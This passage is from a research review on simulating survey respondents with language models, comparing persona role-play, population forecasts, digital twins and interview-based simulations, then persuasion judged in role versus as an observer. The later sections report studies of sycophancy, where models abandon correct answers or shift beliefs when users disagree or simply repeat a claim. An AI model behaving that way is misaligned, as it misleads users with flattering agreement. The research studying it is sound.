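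The models also produced large differences between groups that barely differ in reality. In 28% of the world cases, Sonnet's simulated groups differed by at least 25 percentage points while the real groups differed by at most 10. For Haiku and Llama-3.3-70B, the share reached 41%. One question asked whether the government or people themselves should be responsible for providing for everyone. Real answers differed by less than 5 points between education levels, while simulated answers differed by 74.

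These rates probably overstate the models' errors, again because of the small samples. Suppose 100 people fall into five equal groups, and half of each group in the whole population gives a high answer. Chance alone would then produce an average gap of about 26 points between the sample's highest and lowest groups. A survey of 100 real people would also often pick the wrong group, and Chen and colleagues did not measure how often. Chance can't account for the 74-point gap, whose 95% interval runs from 60 to 86.

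The detailed figures are for single answers, so they also don't show whether a company would make better choices by asking for probabilities. The stereotyping index gives little reason to expect Sonnet to do much better.

### Unusable replies

A list of probabilities is harder to produce than a single letter. Llama-3.1-8B failed to give a usable list in 57% of cases on the US survey and 85% on the world survey, and Haiku failed in 40% on the world survey. Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B never failed. Chen and colleagues limited replies to 100 tokens, and a list for ten options can come close to that, so the limit may have caused some of the failures by cutting lists short.

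The published scores exclude unusable replies, which raises the scores of models that gave many of them. For Llama-3.1-8B and Haiku, the apparent benefit of asking for probabilities depends on whether these replies are counted. If every unusable reply counts as wrong, Llama-3.1-8B's individual accuracy under the distribution prompt falls from 51% to 22% on the US survey and from 18% to 3% on the world survey. Haiku's falls from 27% to 16% on the world survey, slightly below the 17% it scored with single answers.

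A model's single answer can depend on the order of the options. Reversing the order changed about 10% of Sonnet's answers and 11% of Haiku's on the US survey, several times as many as rerunning the same prompt did. On the world survey, it changed 14% of Sonnet's answers and 23% of Haiku's. Chen and colleagues did not repeat this test with the distribution prompt.

### Turning probabilities back into respondents

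Some studies need individual simulated people, for example to see which opinions go together. A researcher can create them by drawing one answer at random according to the probabilities the model gives for each profile, which restores the minority answers that a single reply leaves out. But drawing separately for each question breaks the links between a person's answers.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared random draws with rounding in 14 decision models. In every model, random draws brought the distribution of answers closer to the human one but made the pattern of correlations between questions less like the human pattern. In seven models, they reduced the similarity between the correlation patterns by more than half.

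Ordinary personas have the opposite fault. In Bang and colleagues' study, the personas' opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's. Correcting the overall share for each answer did not fix this. On one survey, the correlations were still 1.5 times as strong as people's in one model and 2.4 times in another. Raising the temperature weakened the correlations, but mainly by making each persona less consistent. People who took the same survey twice, ten days apart, mostly gave the same answers. With a higher temperature and other common remedies, one model's personas were only 33% to 59% as consistent as people.

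Accurate shares on each question therefore don't guarantee realistic simulated people. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, found the same on the World Values Survey. A model with extra training on text by members of each group came closer to the human shares than persona prompts did. Persona prompts were slightly better at reproducing the correlations between questions, but neither method came close to the human pattern of correlations. A researcher who needs only the shares may not need simulated individuals, since a model can also make one forecast for a whole population.

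## One population forecast or many role-played individuals

A researcher can ask a model for a single forecast of a whole population's answers, or have it simulate many individuals and count the answers they choose. Commercial "synthetic populations" usually simulate individuals. Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, compared the two methods using data from Turkey and recommends the forecast. Other researchers have found that simulated individuals improve greatly when the prompt contains enough information about a person's life.

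### Two routes to a distribution

Özkan began with 2,414 people who had answered the World Values Survey in Turkey. A program turned each person's record into a character card with demographic facts, the person's real answers about values, and a short first-person description. The characters varied from the start, since 77% of the cards had a unique profile of values.

For the forecast, the prompt describes a situation, lists several possible reactions, and asks for the population's distribution over them. The forecast is the average of three such requests. For the role-play, the model receives one character card at a time and chooses one reaction as that character. Özkan drew 40 characters at random, collected one choice for each, and counted the choices. Four situations with five random draws each gave 20 comparisons, all using the open model Qwen3.6-35B.

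| Measure (average of 20 comparisons) | One forecast | 40 pooled choices |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most popular option | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Entropy | 1.46 | 0.77 |

Entropy measures how evenly the answers are spread over the options:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The entropy, H, is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and rises as answers spread out. e^H is the number of equally popular options that would have the same entropy. That number was about 4.3 for the forecasts and about 2.2 for the pooled choices.

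Özkan counts a role-played population as collapsed if the share choosing its most popular option exceeds the forecast's top share by more than 0.15. By this rule, 85% of the populations collapsed. The total variation distance between the forecast and the role-played population averaged 0.44. In a smaller test with another model, GLM-5.2, it averaged 0.42.

The small number of characters can't explain this. If 36% of a large population prefer an option, its share in random samples of 40 people has a standard deviation of about 0.08. Chance would seldom add 0.15 to the share, let alone the average difference of 0.33.

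However, this test compares the two routes with each other, not with real people's answers. Suppose 55% of real Turks would choose the most popular reaction. The forecast of 36% would then be wrong by 19 points and the pooled 69% by only 14, yet the role-played population would count as collapsed under Özkan's rule. Özkan acknowledges that the result describes a weakness of role-played populations and does not show that the forecast is realistic.

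The comparison also changes all four properties of the request at once: the voice, the unit, the form of the output and the amount of information about people. The form of the output probably accounts for much of the difference by itself, because asking for one answer per profile removes minority answers even when the model predicts a person's answer instead of answering as that person. Asking for the probability of each answer for each character, then averaging over the 40 characters, would have shown how much of the difference remained.

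Özkan ran a larger test with 16 situations and 25 characters at a time, and found that how strongly the characters gathered on one option depended on the question. The most popular option's share tended to be highest where one answer was clearly sensible. Groups of characters differed more from each other where the choice involved a trade-off that depends on a person's values or budget (a total variation distance of 0.37) than where one answer was sensible (0.11). On questions of taste and identity, 92% of the populations also collapsed. On food preferences, 96% of choices were for a single option.

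### From too narrow to too wide

Özkan's forecast uses verbalized sampling, a technique that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025 to get more varied output from chat models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains it with jokes about coffee. A model asked repeatedly for one joke tends to repeat itself. With verbalized sampling, the user asks for five jokes and the probability of each, and software then draws one from the list. The guide attributes the repetition to "typicality bias", a tendency to prefer familiar text among the people whose judgements companies use to train chat models. Training on those judgements favours the most typical reply, but when the user asks for a list, even the most typical reply contains five different jokes.

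Asking a model for probabilities may not do much to make its answers more varied. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did no better than asking a model for all the answers it could give. But a survey question already lists the options, so the model only has to give their probabilities, and verbalized sampling is then the same as a distribution prompt.

Özkan compared verbalized sampling with human answers, using the Turkish survey data and three models. The score was 100 × (1 − total variation distance). Verbalized sampling scored 7 to 10 points higher than an ordinary silicon sample in every model.

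Verbalized sampling also made the simulated population's answers more varied than real people's, whereas ordinary silicon samples had made them less varied. The standard deviation was 1.26 to 1.37 times the human figure with verbalized sampling, compared with only 0.40 to 0.56 times in the ordinary samples, so the new error is smaller. Changing the temperature between 0.3 and 1.3 left the silicon samples at about half the human spread. Özkan's explanation is that a higher temperature makes each character's answer more variable, but the missing variety is between characters.

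Özkan calls the excess spread a structural property of verbalized sampling, because it appeared in all three models. Liu and colleagues found something similar in stated percentages, which were more even than human answers. A likely cause is that a forecast mixes two things: people's disagreement with each other and the model's uncertainty about where their average lies. The variances of the two add up:

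variance of the forecast = variance among people + variance from uncertainty about their average

Suppose real answers on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2, and the model's information leaves the average uncertain by 1.5 points. The forecast's standard deviation is then √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5, which is 25% wider than the spread of real answers. Such a forecast could be reasonable for one unknown person's answer and still exaggerate how much people disagree.

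Özkan tried two corrections. The first sharpened the forecast by giving the likelier options even more weight, which brought the spread closer to the human one but shifted the average and lost four points. The second narrowed the spread while keeping the average fixed, which brought the ratio down to 1.11 and gained about two points. But a researcher needs some idea of how much real people disagree to know how far to narrow a forecast.

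### When a forecast is a memory

The two routes differed most on a past national election. Özkan removed party preference from the character cards, so that the model had to infer each vote from the person's values. The role-played voters gave the largest party 88.0% of the vote, compared with its actual 42.6%. Their total variation distance from the official result was 0.454, while the forecast's was 0.051.

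Özkan attributes the forecast's accuracy to recall. The official result was well known before the model's training data ended, so the model could repeat it without inferring anything from values. The survey respondents' own reports of their votes were 0.095 from the official result, further than the forecast was. A method that inferred votes from a survey of values would be unlikely to come closer than those reports did.

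Role-playing individual voters failed because the character cards lacked the information that decides votes. The survey did not capture voters' identities or their reactions to the candidates, and supporters of two ideologically distinct parties had almost the same values. A model that picks the likelier party for each character will pick the same party for two characters who look alike. Recalling the national vote share did not solve this problem, because it is little help in working out who voted for whom.

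Most tests of simulated respondents use famous surveys whose results have been online for years, so a model may recall the results instead of predicting them, whether it is asked for a forecast or given a persona. Recall is harmless for someone who only wants the published figure, although looking it up would be safer. It is a problem when researchers treat accuracy on old surveys as evidence that a model can forecast answers to new questions.

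Özkan also tested whether the forecasts involved more than recall. A relevant change to the circumstances in the prompt moved the average opinion by 1.13 points on a ten-point scale, but an irrelevant change, included as a placebo, moved it by 1.49 points. The first shift therefore doesn't show that the model had worked out the consequences of the change. Forecasts for subgroups were also less accurate than using the recalled national figure for every subgroup. Özkan concludes that the national totals are credible, but that recall and sensitivity to wording could explain the apparent knowledge of subgroups.

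Stronger models seem to know more about subgroups than this. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 a few examples and tested whether they could predict the direction of differences between groups. They were right 83% and 81% of the time, compared with 77% for a statistical model based on demographics. On questions held out of its training, the paper's own specialised model had a total variation distance of 0.045, against 0.056 for giving every group the national figure. That is an improvement of about one percentage point, on questions from the same families of surveys that the model had trained on.

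A clean test needs results that didn't exist when the model was trained. The 2020 US election met this condition for Argyle and colleagues' simulated voters, which overstated Donald Trump's share by six points.

### Interviews with a thousand people

Özkan's characters knew little about the matters they had to decide. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested prompts with far more information. In this project, the one Anthis and colleagues describe, an AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours, following a broad script about their life story and views on society. Participants spoke 6,491 words on average.

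The participants then took the General Social Survey and a personality test, played five economic games for real money, and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, which showed how consistent each person's responses were. The original simulations used GPT-4o, and the current version of the paper repeats them with Claude Opus 5.5.

The table shows individual accuracy on 150 questions from the General Social Survey. The simulations that used survey answers were not given the participant's answer to the question being predicted.

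| Source of the predicted answer | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Simulation from a paragraph written by the participant | 59.7% |
| Simulation from five demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

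As in other tests of individual accuracy, demographic facts barely improved on guessing the most common answer. The interview and survey answers together added more than 12 points, which brought the simulation level with a statistical model (72.6%) trained on other participants' answers to the same questions.

People often quote this project's result as 85%, and *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* repeats that figure. It comes from the first version and is the simulation's accuracy divided by people's consistency with themselves. With the current figures, this ratio is 92% for the best simulation and 75% for a method that gives everybody the most common answer, so a high ratio is less impressive than it sounds.

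The richer prompts also made the simulated population more realistic. The standard deviation of the simulated answers was 0.70 times the human figure with demographic facts alone, and 0.87 times with interviews and survey answers. The average correlation between attitudes and political ideology fell from 0.57 to 0.38, compared with 0.26 among the participants. The simulated answers still varied too little and matched ideology too closely, but both errors shrank by more than half. Park and colleagues measured eight such distortions, and the richer prompts closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between demographic simulations and people.

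The economic games were an exception. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 when the model was given demographic facts and 0.29 when it was given all the information about each participant. Predicting the average choice for every participant gave an error of 0.28. A person's life story and opinions apparently do little to help predict how much money they will give to a stranger.

When Park and colleagues replaced each interview transcript with a bullet-point summary, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%, so the facts mattered much more than the participant's own words. Accuracy was still 67.1% when they deleted a random 80% of each transcript. The interviews contained explicit answers to about one survey question in ten, and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor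 at work.

These simulations also combine role-play with prediction. The instructions tell the model to answer exactly as the person would, but then ask it to "predict how this person answered", which is closer to an observer framing than to a persona prompt. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) mixes the two more thoroughly. Its prompt opens with "You are a survey respondent", asks "What is your answer", and ends by asking for the most likely answer "for this respondent". The gains that Park and colleagues found are evidence for giving the model information about individuals, but they don't show that the model should speak as those individuals.

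### Life stories from base models

Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of tests. Having a model invent the life stories is much cheaper. In Anthology, a method by Moon and colleagues (2024), a base model responds to an open request such as "Tell me about yourself", and researchers match the resulting stories to real survey respondents with similar demographics. Kang and colleagues extended these stories into the long interviews they used to study the two US parties.

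The three tests covered what partisans think of each other and what they believe the other side thinks. In one test, Democrats and Republicans rated both parties on traits such as morality and intelligence. The "hostility gap" is the difference between the ratings a party gets from its own members and from its opponents. The table gives the results for ratings of Democrats. Cohen's d is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, and the last column is the Wasserstein distance from the human answers.

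| Source of the ratings | Hostility gap | Cohen's d | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.63 | 2.21 | – |
| Mistral-Small, demographic questions and answers | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.174 |
| Mistral-Small, "You are a Democrat" style profile | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.154 |
| Mistral-Small, Anthology stories | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.103 |
| Mistral-Small, long interviews | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.080 |
| GPT-4o, Generative Agent method | 1.26 | 3.63 | 0.155 |

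With only demographic labels, the base model barely distinguished the parties. With life stories, it produced about 60% of the real gap between them, and its distance from the human distribution halved. GPT-4o came closer to the size of the gap, but its answers varied far too little. Dividing each gap by Cohen's d gives a standard deviation of about 0.35 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.74 for people. The personas based on long interviews had a standard deviation of about 1.0, so they disagreed too much, as Özkan's forecasts did.

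The GPT-4o row does not isolate the effect of model type, because it also reflects the Generative Agent method. In this method, an earlier version of Park and colleagues' procedure, the model writes expert notes about the persona and then reasons about which answer is most likely. Asking for the most likely answer would reduce the variety of any model's answers.

The long interviews also improved on Anthology less consistently than on labels. With another base model, Qwen2.5-72B, the Anthology stories came closer to people's ratings of Republicans than the interviews did (a distance of 0.083 against 0.140). Rejecting passages that contradicted the story so far had a clearer benefit, lowering the distance by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans in the test of what partisans believe the other side thinks of them.

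Kang and colleagues compared persona methods only with each other. A researcher could also ask a model to forecast, for example, the percentage of Democrats who would say that Republicans are immoral, but the study doesn't show whether this would be more accurate than using personas.

*User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026), a dissertation that includes this work, argues more broadly that much of the reported failure of simulated people comes from telling an assistant model to role-play, not from a limitation of language models in general. Companies train assistant models, also called chat models, to be helpful and polite, but people answering surveys are often neither.

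To support this, Kang compared base and assistant models from seven families on five collections of conversations. The base models predicted real users' messages better and preserved more of the messages' variety. Because the comparison used conversations, it is only indirect evidence about how people answer surveys.

The argument fits Özkan's results and the uniformity of GPT-4o, but Park and colleagues' results limit how broadly it applies. Claude Opus 5.5 is an assistant model, and it reached 87% of the human spread with real interviews and survey answers in the prompt, so training as an assistant may make simulation harder but not impossible.

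Kang also estimates that simulation costs about $0.02 per persona-hour, compared with $18 to $61 for an hour of a human participant's time. Özkan argues for the forecast partly because it needs the same small number of requests however large the population is. At these prices, that saving will rarely be large enough to determine which method a researcher should use.

### Digital twins on new questions

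Good results with detailed personas could depend on the model being familiar with the surveys, so Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies for *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. These measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or attitudes to hiring by algorithm. The participants had already answered more than 500 questions about their demographics, personality, abilities and economic preferences. The team put all of each participant's answers into a prompt for GPT-4.1 to create a "digital twin", a simulation of that person. The twin and the person then answered the same new questions.

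The team measured individual accuracy by dividing the average error by the range of the scale and subtracting the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

| Information in the prompt | Individual accuracy | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
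| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The extra answers did not significantly improve accuracy over demographic facts, though they did improve the correlation. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this can happen, using two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. If demographic twins answer 3 for both, each answer is wrong by one point. If the detailed twins answer 3 and 5, each answer is still wrong by one point, but the two people are ranked correctly. Even so, a correlation of 0.2 is weak, about the same as that between height and intelligence.

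The twins also varied less than their human counterparts on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own. The twins' mean answer to a question differed from the human mean by 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error you would expect from a sample of ten people. Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and performance was still modest at best.

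The studies also found that role-played individuals relied on recall. People tend to stick with whichever option is preselected, and the twins showed this default effect strongly in a classic, published experiment but not in a newly designed one. A researcher who tested only the classic version would have credited the twins with a human habit, when their answers probably came from published descriptions of the experiment.

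### Why the results conflict

Özkan also tested backstories, which made the simulation of Turkish survey answers worse. They lowered fidelity by 10 to 11 points in every prompt format and reduced the spread of answers to between 0.20 and 0.37 of the human figure. Özkan suggests that instructions to play a character lead the model to exaggerate a part instead of answering a survey.

This result seems to contradict Kang and colleagues' findings, and the digital-twin results seem to contradict Park and colleagues' findings. But the four studies differ in at least three ways that could explain the apparent contradictions.

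| Study | Model | Account of the person | What it had to match | Effect of the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Özkan | Instruction-following models | Invented story | Turkish survey distributions | 10–11 points worse |
| Kang and colleagues | Base models | Invented interview | US partisans' views of both parties | Mostly closer than with labels |
| Park and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | Real interview and survey answers | The same people's answers to a US survey | 12.4 points better than demographics |
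| Peng and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Real answers to over 500 questions | The same people's answers in new studies | No gain in accuracy, higher correlation |

The type of model could explain why invented stories helped in one study and hurt in another. A base model continues a story in the narrator's voice, so different stories lead to different answers. A chat model may instead treat the story as a character description and choose the answer that best fits that character. But neither Özkan nor Kang and colleagues ran the same stories through both types of model, so this explanation is still a guess.

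The source of the story also matters, because an interview adds facts about a real person, while an invented story adds details that are true of nobody in the survey. Those details can mislead the model if the prompt already contains better information. Kang and colleagues compared their stories with bare demographic labels, which leave plenty of room for improvement. Özkan's cards already held real answers about values, so an invented story could do more harm.

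Özkan's own results support this explanation. When cards contained five of a person's real answers about values, predictions of ten other attitudes were about 3 points better than with demographics alone. Invented stories hurt in the same project, but not always. In a separate task about booking flights, they made GLM-5.2 more sensitive to context and the other two models less so.

Park and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both used real information about real people, so the conflict between their results must have another cause. Their accuracy scores aren't comparable, because one counts exact matches and the other gives credit for near misses. Many of Park and colleagues' survey questions were also close to something in the prompt, whereas Peng and colleagues asked about new situations that were often unrelated to earlier answers.

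An early test by Park and colleagues, on 100 participants with GPT-4o, shows how much this closeness matters. Accuracy was 64.3% when the prompt included answers to other questions from the same block of the survey, and 60.2% when they removed the whole block. Their interview simulations also did no better than the digital twins at predicting behaviour. In the economic games, the correlation between GPT-4o's choices and people's was only 0.09, below the twins' average of 0.20.

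The difference in targets therefore probably explains more of this conflict than the difference in models. Better models are more accurate, but they can't infer an answer from unrelated information. With the same prompt, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-6.1 Sol raised the interview simulations' accuracy by 5 points, less than half of what the interviews and survey answers added for Claude.

None of these defences of simulated individuals compares them with a population forecast. Özkan does make that comparison, but with cards far less detailed than Park and colleagues' interviews. The forecast has beaten thinly described individuals at predicting a population total, but it is unknown whether it would beat individuals built from real interviews. On a new question, neither method could rely on a published result.

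### Forecasting the total and assigning the answers

The two methods can also be combined. Özkan proposes asking for one forecast and then assigning each character an answer that fits both the forecast and the character's card. If the forecast is that 30% of people would object to a policy, the objections go to the 30% of characters whose values make them most likely to object. This keeps the minority answers that are lost when each character is role-played separately, and it requires only one request for each situation.

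Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation*, approach the same problem from the side of the personas. Their method learns from real examples how much weight each persona should have:

p(answer) = Σ πₖ p(answer | persona k)

Here πₖ is the weight of persona k, and the weights add up to 1. The method also adds a real example from the population to each prompt, again chosen by learned weights. Its reviews and news articles resembled human ones more closely than those from competing prompts did, but the team did not test it on opinion surveys.

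Both methods depend on information about the population. Özkan's assigned answers contain any error in the forecast, including its excess spread and anything the model merely remembered. Bui and colleagues need a collection of real responses before they can learn the weights. Once a forecast has supplied the total, the main reason to simulate individuals is to reproduce how real people's answers to different questions are related. Özkan did not test whether the assigned answers do this.

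## Being persuaded in role and predicting persuasion as an observer

Surveys record what people think at one moment, but some simulations also have to show when people change their minds. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, gave eight models the same posts and replies from an online forum. Each model judged every reply twice, once as the person who had written the post and once as an observer predicting that person's reaction. Both judgments concern the same person, use the same information and take the same form, unlike in the comparison of population forecasts with role-played individuals.

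### A forum that records changed minds

On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes their mind replies to the successful argument with the Greek letter delta and explains what changed. Tan and colleagues collected these discussions for *Winning Arguments* (2016). The delta is the correct answer in the experiment because it comes from the person who held the opinion.

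Chen and colleagues built 3,016 pairs of replies to 2,262 posts. Each pair contains two replies to the same post, one that earned a delta without further discussion and one that did not. The models saw each reply separately, so the correct answer was yes half the time.

The persona prompt tells the model that it is the original poster and asks whether the reply "has changed your view". The observer prompt tells the model that it is "an impartial external observer" and asks it to predict whether the reply has changed the poster's view. Both prompts put the post in the system message and the reply in the user's message, so the position of the text can't explain a difference in the model's answers. The word "impartial" might explain it, as might the switch from evaluating to predicting.

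The delta is an imperfect measure of persuasion. *Change My View?* (2026), which covers the same collection, notes that the delta almost certainly understates smaller changes of view. Some replies counted as unsuccessful may also have persuaded the poster after more discussion. Nobody asked human observers to predict the deltas, so it is unclear how well any outsider could predict them.

The measure of agreement with the posters is Cohen's kappa, the unweighted form of the kappa that Huang and Lee used:

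κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Half the replies earned a delta, so chance agreement is 0.5 however often a model answers yes, and kappa is 1 minus twice the share of wrong answers. A wrong answer is either missed persuasion, where the model answers no to a reply that earned a delta, or false persuasion, where it answers yes to a reply that did not.

### Fewer predicted changes of mind

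When answering in role, the models did little better than chance. Their agreement with the posters ranged from a kappa of 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, so they were right 54% to 59% of the time. The models agreed more with each other (kappa 0.190 to 0.548) than with the posters.

GLM-4.7 missed persuasion in 30.9% of its judgments and wrongly reported it in 13.4%. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite missed it in 8.0% and wrongly reported it in 37.6%. MiniMax-M2.5 made the two errors about equally often.

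As observers, all eight models predicted less persuasion than in role. In every model, missed persuasion rose and false persuasion fell, and missed persuasion became the far more common error. The change was largest in Gemini.

| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | In role | As observer |
|---|---|---|
| Missed persuasion (share of all judgments) | 8.0% | 38.2% |
| False persuasion (share of all judgments) | 37.6% | 8.6% |
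| Total error | 45.6% | 46.8% |
| Replies judged persuasive | 79.6% | 20.4% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.088 | 0.064 |

Gemini was about equally accurate in role and as an observer. In role, it accepted 84% of the replies that had earned a delta and 75% of those that had not. As an observer, it predicted persuasion for 24% of the first group and 17% of the second. Its overall persuasion rate was 30 percentage points too high in role and 30 points too low as an observer.

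For the other seven models, Chen and colleagues say that the kind of error changed but do not claim that agreement improved. They plot the observer kappas without discussing them. The overall persuasion rate became less accurate for at least one of the seven, MiniMax. In role, it judged 50.1% of replies persuasive, almost exactly the true share, so its more sceptical observer predictions must have been further off.

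People tend to err in the other direction, expecting persuasive messages to influence others more than themselves, which psychologists call the third-person effect. The comparison is loose, though, because both of the models' tasks were about the same poster, and neither was about the model's own susceptibility.

### Accommodation or a higher threshold

Chen and colleagues think a model in role tends to go along with an argument because the argument is addressed to it. They link this to sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with users. They think a model acting as an observer is less affected because the argument is addressed to somebody else.

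A simpler description is that the observer framing raised the threshold for answering yes. Suppose the model gives each reply a persuasiveness score and answers yes when the score is above a threshold. Raising that threshold would make the model miss more cases of persuasion and report fewer false ones, even if the scores did not change.

Gemini's results fit this description well. Its share of yes answers fell from 79.6% in role to 20.4% as an observer, so at least 59.2% of its judgments had to change. It gave the same judgment in both roles for 41% of replies, which is the most agreement possible, after rounding. Almost no reply can therefore have convinced the observer but not the model in role, whereas about 4% would have if the two sets of judgments were unrelated. Random variation probably didn't cause the changes either, because Gemini gave the same answer in all three runs of the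 persona prompt for 94.5% of replies. With such a large shift, moderate changes in how the model ranked the replies could still go undetected.

Chen and colleagues argue that a uniform change of threshold doesn't explain the drop in persuasion. They sorted the replies by whether they appealed to reason, emotion or credibility. The models' persuasion rate fell by 23.5 to 26.0 points for replies that appealed to reason, alone or in combination, but by only 13.9 to 19.7 points for the rest. The rate also fell by different amounts for two groups of replies that had nearly equal rates in role (50.1% for reason alone and 49.1% for emotion with credibility).

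This is weak evidence, because fewer than 3% of the replies made no appeal to reason. Only about 60 relied on emotion alone and about a dozen on credibility alone. A uniform change of threshold also doesn't have to lower the share of yes answers equally in every group. For example, two groups of replies could each have half their scores above a threshold of 50, with scores spread evenly from 45 to 55 in the first group and from 0 to 100 in the second. Raising the threshold to 55 would reduce the share of yes answers to zero in the first group but only to 45% in the second.

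Accommodation could lower the threshold in role, so the two accounts are compatible. But other causes would have the same effect. An "impartial" observer may be harder to impress. A model's predictions of deltas may also reflect the fact that most replies on the real forum don't earn one. Neither prompt mentions that half of the replies in this sample did, so the model's rate of yes answers could be reasonable for the forum but too low for this sample.

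Researchers could test these explanations by removing "impartial" from the prompt, telling the observer that half the replies succeeded, and asking for a probability instead of a yes or no. Probabilities would show whether the role changes how the model ranks the replies or only its cut-off for answering yes.

### Evidence that models accommodate

Other experiments make accommodation plausible. Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, searched two small model families for internal features that respond to signs of an addressee, such as the chat format or an opinion stated in the first person, and for opposite features that respond when those signs are missing. They then added one feature at a time to the model's internal activity. When a user questioned a correct answer, the chat version of Gemma-2-9B normally abandoned it 75% of the time. Adding one of the addressee features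 raised this to 85%, and adding its opposite lowered it to 74%. Across several tests of sycophancy, 58 of 60 such additions had the expected effect in the chat version, but none of 32 did in the base version.

Sun and colleagues also trained two base models on conversations in which the user was always called John. The resulting chat models were about as sycophantic towards people with other names as towards John, which suggests that having someone to address matters more than who that person is. However, the model is answering a user in both ChangeMyView prompts, which differ in whether the argument in the message is directed at the model.

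Models playing the targets of persuasion can also change their stated beliefs without hearing an argument. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5 as a persuader with one that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the claim. On a scale from 0 to 1, repetition moved an ordinary simulated target 0.076 further on average than GPT-5's arguments did. In one conversation about internet censorship, repetition moved the target's belief from 0.03 to 0.92, while GPT-5's arguments barely moved it. This looks much more like going along with the persuader than weighing evidence. The experiment had no observer condition, so it can't show whether predicting as an observer would help.

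A weaker hint comes from *What Did They Mean?* (2026), in which models interpreted ambiguous social situations. The models sided with the narrator in 13 of 36 first-person accounts and 7 of 36 third-person ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Which cues moved towards the human pattern

Chen and colleagues also examined which features of the texts predicted persuasion. The table gives odds ratios, where a value above 1 means that more of the feature was associated with more persuasion. An asterisk marks statistical significance.

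| Feature | Posters | Models in role |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the reply | 1.46* | 1.36* |
| Links in the reply | 1.16* | 1.11* |
| New vocabulary in the reply | 1.15* | 0.91* |
| Definitive words in the reply, such as "certainly" | 1.07* | 1.01 |
| Lists and other formatting in the reply | 1.06 | 1.05* |
| "We" and "our" in the reply | 1.03 | 0.90* |
| Length of the post | 0.95* | 0.83* |
| "I" and "my" in the post | 0.99 | 1.16* |

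People found replies more persuasive when they introduced new vocabulary, whereas the models favoured replies that stayed close to the wording of the post. Under the observer framing, the models' weights moved closer to the human ones on most of the features where the two had differed, and the weight on the length of the post moved the most. Two weights moved further away, as the models gave even more weight to "I" and "my" in the post and even less to the length of the reply, which they had already underweighted.

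The design undermines part of this comparison. Whenever a post appears in the data, it appears once with a successful reply and once with an unsuccessful one, so the post alone cannot predict which reply succeeded. The posters' odds ratios for its features must therefore be close to 1, though they can differ slightly because the analysis also adjusts for the features of the reply. So the largest move towards the human pattern was towards a value that the sampling had largely fixed. The features of the replies are a fairer test, and the strongest of them, length, moved away from the human pattern.

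Agreement with the posters did not clearly differ between claims of fact, judgments of value and proposals for policy, whether the model answered in role or as an observer.

### A named character who stands firm

An often-cited result seems to show that a third-person prompt reduces sycophancy. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) told models to defend a position in a debate while the user kept disagreeing. One prompt called the model "an independent thinker who values honesty and critical reasoning". Another began "You are Andrew" and described Andrew in the same words. The idea of using a name came from psychological research on people who talk to themselves by name.

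The model answers as Andrew, though, not as an observer. The prompt instructs it to be Andrew and to answer "using first-person pronoun as Andrew", so this is a persona prompt written partly in the third person. The comparison tests whether a model concedes less as a named character than as "you".

The table shows how many of five turns the models lasted, on average, before they abandoned their assigned position in the debates or, in a separate test, failed to correct a false assumption in the user's question.

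| Model | Debate, "you" | Debate, Andrew | False assumption, "you" | False assumption, Andrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.10 | 4.02 | 1.83 | 1.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.81 | 4.56 | 1.59 | 1.46 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.36 | 3.87 | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 3.27 | 4.40 | 3.28 | 2.87 |
| GPT-4o | 4.90 | 4.83 | 3.25 | 3.04 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.59 | 4.74 | 3.08 | 3.43 |

The name Andrew helped nine of the 11 models in the debates, especially the small ones. The strongest already held out almost to the end without it. On false assumptions, nine of the 11 did slightly worse as Andrew, but the differences between prompts were not statistically significant for any model.

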